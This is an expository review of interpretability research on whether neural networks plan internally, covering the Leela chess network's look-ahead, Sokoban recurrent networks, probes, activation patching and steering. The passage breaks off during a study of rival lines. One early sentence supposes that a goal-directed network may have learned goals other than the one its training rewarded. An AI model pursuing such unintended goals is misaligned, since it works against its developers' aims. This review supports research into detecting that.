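# Evidence of look-ahead and planning inside neural networks

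## What planning inside a network means and how it is tested

A neural network plans internally if it computes steps that it would take later and its present step depends on them. Ordinary chess engines plan because programmers built a search procedure into them. The engine tries out moves on a model of the board, scores the positions that follow and plays the move that leads to the best score. Researchers have looked for similar planning in networks that have no built-in search procedure and gained all their skill through training. They have studied a chess network, networks that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, small networks that find paths, and language models that write rhyming verse.

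Researchers study planning inside networks partly for safety. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, point out that a network that reasons towards goals may have learned goals other than the one its training rewarded, and that knowing how it represents plans could help people notice this. The research faces two difficulties. People mean different things by planning, and a network's internal numbers are unlabelled, so every claim that a network represents a future step rests on an indirect test.

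### How a network computes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training), and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights are the same in every forward pass, while the activations change with the input, so any plan for a particular chess position must be in the activations.

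Most of the networks in question are transformers, the type behind present-day language models. A transformer processes tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of a word; in the chess network, which comes from the engine Leela Chess Zero, each of the 64 squares is a token. For every token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, give an equation for it that, leaving out a rescaling step, comes to this:

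h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the list at the start and h(L) is the list after layer L. The attention terms come from attention heads, which copy information from some tokens to others. The MLP terms come from multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token's list separately. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one of them and see what difference it makes.

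A language model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones and produces one new token per forward pass, so a plan inside it concerns text that has not been generated yet. The chess network passes information between squares in any direction. The main Sokoban networks are recurrent and carry activations from one step of the game to the next.

### Look-ahead, plans and search

Look-ahead means using a representation of a future step to choose the present one, and it requires considering only one sequence of steps. A Sokoban player who walks round to the far side of a box because the box has to go left and then up is looking ahead, even if the player considers no other route. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) claim only that the chess network looks ahead. They did not test whether it compares several lines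 of play, which they say might be called search.

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They also define a stricter notion, the causally represented plan, which has two requirements. Let z be the network's current activations, s a situation that could arise later, and m a simple model, such as a logistic regression. First, m must predict from z and s, with sufficient accuracy on average, the action the network will take in s. Second, if someone edits z so that m predicts a different action, the network must then take that action. The second requirement rules out information in the activations that predicts the network's behaviour but plays no part in producing it.

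The same group defines search more strictly. A network searches if it generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. It can do this roughly, without representing each future situation exactly, but it must choose among competing plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also studied Sokoban. They defined planning in a way that could apply to a network without an explicit world model, meaning a component built to predict how the environment will respond. Under their definition, a network plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. They looked for plans by decoding them from the network's activations, and tested whether the plans influenced its actions by editing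 those activations. For evaluation, they relied on examples in which the plan changed from an infeasible route to a feasible one. Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish, because a plan can improve step by step without anything in the network scoring it.

The definitions differ. A network that causally represents one plan but never evaluates it has a plan by Taufeeque and colleagues' standard but fails Bush and colleagues' condition on evaluation. A network that forms a route, detects that it leads nowhere and replaces it could meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions without ever holding two routes at once, but it is doubtful that this counts as search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. The two groups studied Sokoban networks of the same design and disagreed about whether the networks search, probably in part because their definitions differ.

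In language models, the future step is a word. Researchers study these models using features, which are directions or units in the activations that each stand for one recognisable concept. They find these features with an auxiliary model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes features for a word that the model has yet to write. In forward planning, such a representation causes the model to write the word, and in backward planning, it shapes the preceding words so that the planned word will fit.

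### The heuristics explanation

A network could act as though it planned without representing any future step. It could instead rely on heuristics, which in this debate are learned rules that map the current situation directly to a good action. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork. A knight that attacks two pieces at once often wins one of them, and a network can learn to play the fork by recognizing its geometry on the board. Training rewards the move because of the later capture, but the network's activations need not represent that capture. Enough such rules might account for very strong play.

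There is some reason to expect a network to work like a big collection of rules. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with a residual stream tend to add together the results of many shallow circuits and to improve their predictions a little at each layer.

So good play is not enough to show that a network plans, and neither are subtler signs. Sokoban networks of the kind that both groups studied solve more puzzles if they get extra computing time before the first move. Bush and colleagues ask whether even such behaviour, which resembles deliberation, is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". One way to distinguish the two explanations is to interfere with whatever represents a later step inside the network, which should particularly harm the choice of the present step if the network looks ahead, but not if it relies only on heuristics.

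Researchers also pick cases in which simple rules are likely to fail. Jenner and colleagues removed every chess puzzle that a smaller, weaker network could solve, reasoning that the rest were more likely to require look-ahead.

The distinction between heuristics and look-ahead is not always clear. A network may use heuristics in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones, and Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for some positions. Search itself can use heuristics to score plans. A rule that a certain pattern of pieces means a rook will soon land on a certain square is arguably a heuristic too, though its output is a future move. Evidence of look-ahead therefore doesn't show how the network arrived at the future move.

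### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. To look for a plan in Sokoban, researchers let the network play a few thousand games, record the activations for each square, note the direction in which a box later left that square, and train the probe to predict that direction from the activations. They then test the probe on new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each direction by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results.

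High accuracy shows that a probe can extract the information from the activations, but the probe may be computing that information itself. This is a serious worry with future moves because the best line of play follows from the present position, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any set of numbers that preserves the position. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information even from random features.

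A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is the same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network, which has the same structure but no training. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the move two turns ahead reached 92% accuracy on the chess network and 15% on such a copy, so the probe could not have been working out most of the moves itself. Bush and colleagues instead compared their probes with ones that received the raw board in place of the network's activations.

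*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a further check for probes on language tasks. In a control task, each word gets a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and the probe has to predict it. Because the labels are random, any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% would be poor evidence about the network.

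Comparing a probe with a baseline cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, not to support causal claims. They also warn against concluding much from a probe's failure, since the probe may be too simple to decode the information in the form the network stores it. Failure to find rejected options is especially ambiguous, because researchers normally train these probes to predict what the network goes on to do, so a rejected move was never a correct answer in training.

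### Changing activations

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations in the middle of a forward pass and observe the output. One way of doing this is activation patching. It starts from two inputs that differ in some small respect, for instance a chess position (the "clean" input) and the same position with one pawn missing (the "corrupted" input). The researcher runs the network on the corrupted input and saves its activations. Then comes a run on the clean input, in which the researcher swaps in the saved activations at one place, say one square in one layer, and lets the rest of the forward pass proceed as normal. The size of the effect is

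effect = M(clean run) − M(patched run)

where M is a measure of performance, such as the log odds of the best move. A large effect means that the activations at that place carried information which differed between the two inputs and on which the output depended.

The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). At 50% the log odds are 0, so an intervention that lowers them by 1.5 leaves a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to about 67%, but from 99% only to about 96%, because it always multiplies the odds by about 0.22. On this scale, damage to a very confident output is visible even when the percentage hardly changes.

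Patching can also copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this version. The result can be measured as the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, though a patch can overshoot and score above 1 or push the wrong way and score below 0. Roughly, corrupting a clean run tests whether the information at some place is necessary, and repairing a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests depend on the choice of inputs. If the two positions differ in many ways, most of the activations will differ too, and the patch will reveal nothing specific about future moves.

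Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting the component to zero or to its average value. If the behaviour collapses, either the component was necessary or the damage was general. Researchers have to remove something else of similar size and compare the results to tell which. If nothing happens, the component may still contribute to the behaviour, since networks often compute the same thing along several pathways and one can compensate for the loss of another. Barez and colleagues report that the mechanisms researchers isolate typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so even a successful ablation study tends to leave a good deal of the behaviour unexplained.

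With steering, researchers add to activations or scale them so that the network represents something different. In its basic form

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list of activations, v a direction that goes with the desired content (often the weights of a probe) and α the strength of the push. For planning this is the most direct of the methods, because it can write in a plan that the network did not have. If the probe's reading for a box changes from "right" to "up" after the edit, and the network then pushes the box up, the representation meets the causal requirement in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length, to check that not just any push of that size would do. The strength needs care as well: Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make their network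 act at random and that weak ones might do nothing.

Successful steering does not by itself show that a network looks ahead. Every network has to represent its immediate move somewhere just before the output, and an edit there will change the move whether or not the network looks ahead. Evidence for look-ahead requires that editing the representation of a later step changes the present move. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful edit also does not reveal how the network normally arrives at the representation. The edit may act on several features at once, or through a pathway the network does not otherwise use.

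*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines whether interventions put a network into states that no real input would produce. This can happen easily. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the disc's right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top gives a patched point about 1.41r from the centre. This point lies outside the disc, although both of its coordinates came from real activations.

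Grant and colleagues measured departures from the natural range in three widely used methods. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others can switch on pathways that have no role in the network's normal operation, and these may produce exactly the behavior the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues also mention language-model experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

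For these reasons, a single intervention is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used to discover it. The replacement requirement is hard to meet. Jenner and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they have no precise description of how the chess network implements look-ahead.

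### What would count as a rejected alternative

A network can look ahead, or represent a plan that causally affects its behavior, while considering only one path. Deliberate choice is often thought to require alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes one natural account, in which an agent reasoning about what to do starts from a set of alternatives, none of them yet performed, and weighs the considerations for and against each. An agent that considered only one course of action would carry it out without having preferred it to anything else.

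The chess network gives every legal move a probability, so it represents them all in a weak sense. But it may assign a move 3% using a heuristic, without computing any of the move's consequences. Four questions help to establish whether a network did more than assign a probability to an option it did not take.

- Does the network represent the alternative at the same time as the path it takes? If it represents one route early on and a different one later, it has revised a plan, and revision requires no more than one route at any moment. Probes can mislead here. A probe that gives two directions equal scores may have picked up two routes, or it may simply be a poor guide to one.

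- Does changing the alternative alter the choice? If researchers erase the representation of the losing option and the probability of the winning one stays where it was, the losing option may have been a by-product. Strengthening it until the network switches is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit may have introduced an option that had no influence before.

- Does the network evaluate the alternative by its predicted results? Two options can compete without any forecast, with the stronger heuristic carrying the day. Better evidence would be activations that track how well each option turns out, together with a choice that changes when researchers alter the predicted result and leave the option itself alone.

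- Does the alternative persist after the choice? Its trace might vanish within the same forward pass, or it might remain several moves later, when the network could still fall back on it. Search does not require persistence, since a search program can discard its losing lines as it goes. But if the trace disappears as soon as another path takes over, it becomes hard to tell an option that the network weighed and turned down from an early draft of the plan it followed.

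## How a chess network represents a move it has yet to play

The network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero plays well even without the engine's search procedure, choosing each move in a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues considered chess a good test of whether such a network looks ahead or relies on heuristics, because people know how to write chess programs by hand and so know what sort of reasoning to look for. They concluded that in some difficult positions the network represents the move it will play on its next turn, and that its choice of the present move depends on that representation.

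### The network and its training

Leela Chess Zero uses its network to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play and counts how often it visits each move. The network has two outputs. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, which steers the search towards likely moves, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. After searching, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and worked mainly with the policy head. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search on the chess site Lichess, reached a rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

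Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that the network trains on games the engine played against itself, and that its policy head learns to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each move in a position. If 80% of the visits went to one knight move, the target for that move is 80%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. A network would match these targets better if it could work out the consequences of moves, so training somewhat favors look-ahead. But the targets contain only the visit shares for the present move, not the lines the search explored, and a network could also approach them by learning a great many patterns.

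The network has 15 layers and, by Jenner and colleagues' count, 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Sandmann and colleagues put the figure at about 95 million.) Each square's residual stream holds 768 numbers, and each layer has 24 attention heads. After the last layer, a small network turns each square's numbers into two new lists, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its end. The score of a move from square a to square b is the product

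score(a → b) = start(a) · end(b)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The policy head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

A move's score therefore depends only on the final activations of two squares. From this, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

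Before starting, the researchers trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the game's history. It normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one, which is awkward for experiments that alter the board, because an altered board has no history. The new version played as well as the original.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

The positions come from Lichess, which generates puzzles automatically from human games. In each puzzle the player to move has one winning move, and the database also records the best line of play for both sides. In the study's running example, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, which exposes the black king on h8. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4, which is the third move when each player's turn is counted separately.

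Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500. Most of the rest were too easy: Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to at least one of the winning player's moves. They also dropped puzzles in which the main network gave less than 50% to any of those moves. A network that fails a puzzle may be looking ahead along a wrong line, but researchers wouldn't know which of the many wrong lines to look for. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because without an obvious reply there would be no single third move to find.

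Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. Unrelated puzzles were too different to be informative, so the team made small changes that spoiled the winning move for a reason that was not obvious, and used the weak network to find such changes automatically. For each puzzle, a program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square, which usually gave a few hundred legal boards. It kept a board only if it met these conditions:

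- The main network's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
- The main network did not rate the new position as much better for the player, since a change can spoil the old best move simply by offering a queen to capture.

The program chose the remaining board that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the running example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A pawn there would block the rook's check, so White would have given up the knight for nothing.

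The team set the numerical thresholds by looking at puzzles, without consulting the results of their experiments. Experimental results did play a part in the decision to filter with a weak network. In a blog post on the study, Jenner and colleagues recall that experiments on ordinary puzzles had given noisy and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner once they removed the puzzles a weak network could solve. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes apply only to the 2.5% of puzzles that passed the filter.

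### The square where the rook will land

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the running example, the most influential square changes during the forward pass. In the early layers it is h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land.

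The team expected h6 to matter because it holds the only difference between the boards at the start of the forward pass, and g6 because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from that square at the end. The influence of h4 surprised them. The boards are identical on h4, so its activations can differ in the middle layers only because attention heads have brought in information from other squares. By then, h4 evidently holds information that follows from the change on h6 and that the network needs to choose the knight move.

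The same thing happened across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison makes the test of the look-ahead hypothesis stricter, because the team fixed the third move's square in advance but picked the most influential of the 61 other squares separately for each puzzle.

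Jenner and colleagues also measured the effect on the value head's log odds of winning and got similar results. This is unsurprising, since the two heads share all 15 layers, but it suggests that the network uses the information on h4 to evaluate the position as well as to choose a move.

The average hides a lot of variation between puzzles. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually think of a reason, though Jenner conceded that these explanations might not persuade anyone else.

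### Attention heads that link the two moves

If the choice of the knight move depends on information about h4, some part of the network has to carry that information to g6. To find it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

An attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights, each setting how much information one square receives from another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the running example, this is the weight from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because the information goes from a later move to an earlier one, although everything happens within one forward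 pass.

To test this, they set that single weight to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to below 20%. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights in all. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

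In most puzzles, however, removing the weight did less damage than this. Jenner and colleagues think other heads may also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

They also looked for the opposite process, in which the network computes the consequences of the third move. They used "piece-movement heads", whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. A rook head, for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. By inspecting attention weights, the team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

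Monroe and Chalmers, who helped to build Leela's transformers, report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that most heads in a larger network of the same family follow the movement of one type of piece. These heads change little from position to position, even if no such piece is left on the board. A rook head of this kind would be suited to representing a future move because it would link h4 with the squares a rook could reach from there before any rook has arrived.

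In the experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left open the connection back to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move while losing access to its consequences. In the running example, they would block what the rook heads carry out of h4, except to d4. (The example only illustrates the method. The experiment used puzzles whose solutions go on beyond the third move, so that there would be consequences left to work out.)

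In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The first control is more useful because it shows that the damage depends on which piece will move to the square. If the square were important for some general reason, cutting it off from bishop heads should also have lowered the log odds.

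### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching and ablation experiments show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network's activations identify the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. They modelled it on L12H12, which computes part of each attention weight by comparing the activations of two squares. The probe takes the target square of the first move, t1, compares it with every square y on the board, and gives each a score:

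s(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t1)) + c

Here h(y) and h(t1) are the residual streams of the two squares after a given layer. U and V are tables of weights that reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a constant. Training sets all three. The scores then become probabilities for t3, the target square of the third move:

P(t3 = y | t1) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(z))

where the sum runs over all 64 squares z. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately. For the running example, t1 is g6 and the probe should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe of the same form starts from the third move's target square and predicts the square the piece comes from.

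The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, the probe reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even random weights preserve much of the information about where the pieces stand. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the test on the original network, which still received the game's history, and reached 90% on 23,601 solved puzzles, so the extra training that removed the history did not create the result.

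The probe can identify the future move, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction the probe had found often harmed the network's play, but that random changes to the activations did similar harm. The team also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made the network choose a different move. The patching experiments show that the network uses something on that square, but they don't identify it as a move, so the case for look-ahead depends on combining the two kinds of evidence.

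### Hard puzzles, sacrifices and the opponent's reply

The selection of puzzles limits how widely the conclusion applies, but it does not seem to have produced the effects. Because the altered boards were chosen to ruin the winning move, patching is bound to do damage somewhere, but nothing in the selection favours the third move's target square over the other 61. Using only solved puzzles does not explain the effects either, since Sandmann and colleagues also found them in puzzles where the network's middle layers reach the solution but the network outputs a different move.

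Jenner and colleagues report that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though they did not measure this systematically. They add that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in such positions, which add up over a game. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, but that it has little influence when heuristics already determine the move.

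The filtering also left a high proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. Nearly all the effects are weaker in the other 17%. For L12H12 the result reverses, and zeroing the 4,095 other weights does more damage than zeroing the one that links the two moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something different in these positions, or that parts of the network specialise in sacrifices. The patching result holds up better, since the third move's square stands out in both groups. L12H12's role is therefore established mainly for tactics in which a player gives up a piece and follows up elsewhere.

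The opponent's reply fits this account less well. A chess program that looks ahead two turns has to consider the reply, because the position in which the rook moves to h4 exists only once Black has taken the knight. Yet the team found no sign that the squares of the second move are nearly as important as the third move's target. They suggest this may be because the replies in these puzzles are obvious, or because removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse. In most of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so the importance of its target square cannot be tested separately. Where the two squares differ, patching the reply's target square had only a small effect, and so did cutting L12H12's connection from the third move's target to the second's.

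Obvious replies may well be enough to explain this. But the results are also compatible with a network that has learned that the rook move tends to follow the knight sacrifice, and goes straight from one to the other without representing the capture in between.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A reader commenting on the blog post by Jenner and colleagues used the running example to argue for a different explanation. The network may have learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that worked like this would need information about h4 to check whether the pattern applied, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice even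 though it had never worked through the moves.

The reader proposed a way to test whether a network goes through the moves or matches patterns. The network would be trained both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but the training data for the second task would leave out one type of mate. If the network goes through the moves, it should still be able to predict those mates, because it can choose the right moves and assess where they lead. If it matches patterns, it should fail, because the training data never labelled that pattern as a mate.

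Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between a rule about these exact squares and a general procedure. The rule can gradually broaden to cover the mirror image on the other side of the board, then other pieces that could capture on g6, then other files. He placed the network somewhere between the two and pointed to the attention heads, which perform the same function in a wide range of positions.

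The probe supports him on this. It uses the same U and V for every square and every puzzle, so the link between the first move's target and the third's must be much the same across thousands of different tactics. If the network held only a list of conditions for the knight sacrifice, that list would involve g8, h6 and h7 as much as h4, and it is not clear why h4 alone should be so easy to pick out from g6. The piece-movement heads are further evidence, since the damage depended on which piece was going to arrive. These findings make it likely that the network represents the rook's move itself, even if a learned pattern produces the representation.

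Jenner and colleagues' evidence is enough to show look-ahead, but not a causally represented plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, because all of the interventions remove or corrupt information and none inserts a different future move.

### The missing algorithm and the single line of play

The results do not show which algorithm the network uses. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described two that would be consistent with them. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's checkmate on h4, and work back to a first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several possible first moves, work out good continuations for each, and use those continuations to judge the first moves. The first algorithm requires the network to represent only the line it will play, while the second also involves representing moves it later rejects.

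Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, have since worked out some of the computation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention heads and MLPs with features and traced how these affect one another and the final move. Their main example is a queen capture on h7 that gives immediate checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. Three features carry information from d3 to h7 about the bishop's control of h7. Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied it onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Look-ahead needs such calculations about attack and defence, but because the mate is immediate, this example does not show how a later move influences an earlier one. In a separate position, Lin and colleagues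 recover the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported and trace more of the computation behind it. These worked examples still do not provide an algorithm that accounts for the network's play in general.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle. Their data could hardly have shown the network comparing lines, because they chose puzzles with a single best line and trained the probe only on the third move of that line. Their blog post describes how a network might look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that heuristics marked as safe.

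Jenner suspects that the network does sometimes compare lines, and the team briefly tested this on a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a winning attack. The network's evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as though either route to mate was enough to keep it high. Jenner told Filan that the team never published this because they had no reliable way of finding many such positions. It is the project's only result that bears directly on rejected alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines both longer lines and rival moves in more detail.

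## Longer lines and rival moves in the chess network

Jenner and colleagues followed the winning line only as far as the player's second turn. Cruz studied the same version of the Leela network to find out how much further ahead it represents moves, and whether it also represents a rival to the line it plays. The player makes the first, third, fifth and seventh moves, and the opponent makes the second, fourth and sixth.

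### Sorting puzzles by their squares

The look-ahead effects are weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. Longer lines can reuse squares in many more ways, and averaging over all of them would mix positions that the network processes differently. Cruz therefore labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice from the previous section has moves to g6, g6 and h4, so its label is 112. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent replies on a new square, usually to capture something there, and the player's second move lands on that same square.

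The label 11223 describes a five-move line. The player moves to one square and the opponent replies on it, the same happens on a second square, and the player's third move is to a third square. The player's first two moves are typically sacrifices. The labels ignore starting squares because these made no significant difference when Cruz split the 112 puzzles by them.

The effects of patching differ even among the three-move types. Patching the third move's target square does the most damage in 112 puzzles, less in 123 and least in 122. Patching L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's, lowers the log odds of the right move by 0.73 in 112 puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to about 33%. This is the largest effect of any head in any three-move type. In 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12, and in 122 and 123 puzzles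 no single head matters much. L12H12 contributes more to lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, contributes more to five-move lines that do not.

### How far ahead the network represents moves

For lines of five moves, Cruz again patched one square at a time. The effect of patching the fifth move's square depends on how the last three moves share squares.

| Puzzle type | Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
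|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The fourth lands where the third did, and the fifth goes elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The fifth lands where the fourth did | Barely visible |

The order is the same as for the third move in 112, 123 and 122 puzzles. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network processes the third and fifth moves in similar ways.

The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square has a small effect in most puzzle types, and in 1123456 puzzles a probe predicted the square only slightly better from the trained network than from a randomly initialised copy. The 2,200 seven-move puzzles also passed a looser filter than the others. The weaker network could give the winning first move a probability of up to 20%, rather than 5%, and the opponent's reply did not have to be obvious. Cruz concludes that the seventh move,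 the player's fourth turn, is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Leela networks can nevertheless solve longer puzzles. Lin and colleagues tested the newer BT4 network on Lichess mates without search. Its accuracy was 97% for mate in two, 89% for mate in three, 78% for mate in four and 71% for mate in five, where the mate comes on the ninth move. A network can start such a line correctly by recognising a promising attack, without representing the ninth move. On each later turn, it runs a new forward pass with the mate one turn closer.

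It is unclear how the network uses the opponent's moves, which are the second and fourth in the line. When no other move shared the square of one of these moves, patching that square never had a significant direct effect. Yet in 12345 puzzles Cruz's probes predicted the opponent's squares with high accuracy, so the activations contain information about the replies. Part of this accuracy may not depend on training, since the probe was also comparatively accurate on the second move in the randomly initialised copy. The fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth, which would be odd if the network worked out moves in order, because it would need the fourth move before it could choose the fifth.

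### A head that responds to patterns of squares

L12H12 also carries information from moves after the third. In puzzles of type 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In type 11234, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's more weakly. In a few seven-move types, it carries a little information from the seventh move's square to the first's.

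Cruz proposes that the head responds to a pattern in three consecutive moves. It draws strongly on the third move's square if the first two moves landed on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as when a player sacrifices a piece and follows up on another square. It draws on the third move's square less if all three squares differ, and not at all if the third move lands on the same square as the second. The pattern can occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and if it occurs twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence.

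Some puzzle types do not fit this pattern. In 12334 puzzles, the head draws on the third move's square when it should draw mainly on the fifth's. In 12344 puzzles, it should move some information from the third move's square to the first's, but it does not.

A head that does the same job at several distances is unlikely to implement a memorised rule about one kind of two-turn combination. But this does not show that the network plays through the line step by step. Within one layer, the head copies information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, skipping the third's, whereas a conventional search program would usually pass the result of a late position back through each earlier one. A general rule about sacrifices and the squares that matter after them could produce the same behaviour, and Cruz acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated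 pattern matching.

### Patching a rival line

To study alternatives, Cruz searched the whole Lichess database for positions with two competing lines, A and B, where A starts with the first move that the network rates higher. Here 1A and 1B are the two first moves, and 3A and 3B are the moves that would follow on the player's next turn. The main requirements were:

- The network gives both 1A and 1B a probability of at least 30%.
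- After either first move, it gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one follow-up at least 70%.
- 1A, 1B, 3A and 3B land on four different squares.
- One of the two lines is the database's winning line, which is three moves long and does not end in checkmate.
- The much weaker network fails to find the winning first move.

Of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 (about 1 in 6,700) passed. The two first moves in these puzzles are equal mainly in the network's estimate, although Cruz describes them as about equally good. A Lichess puzzle has only one winning move, so the rival move is probably worse in most of these positions.

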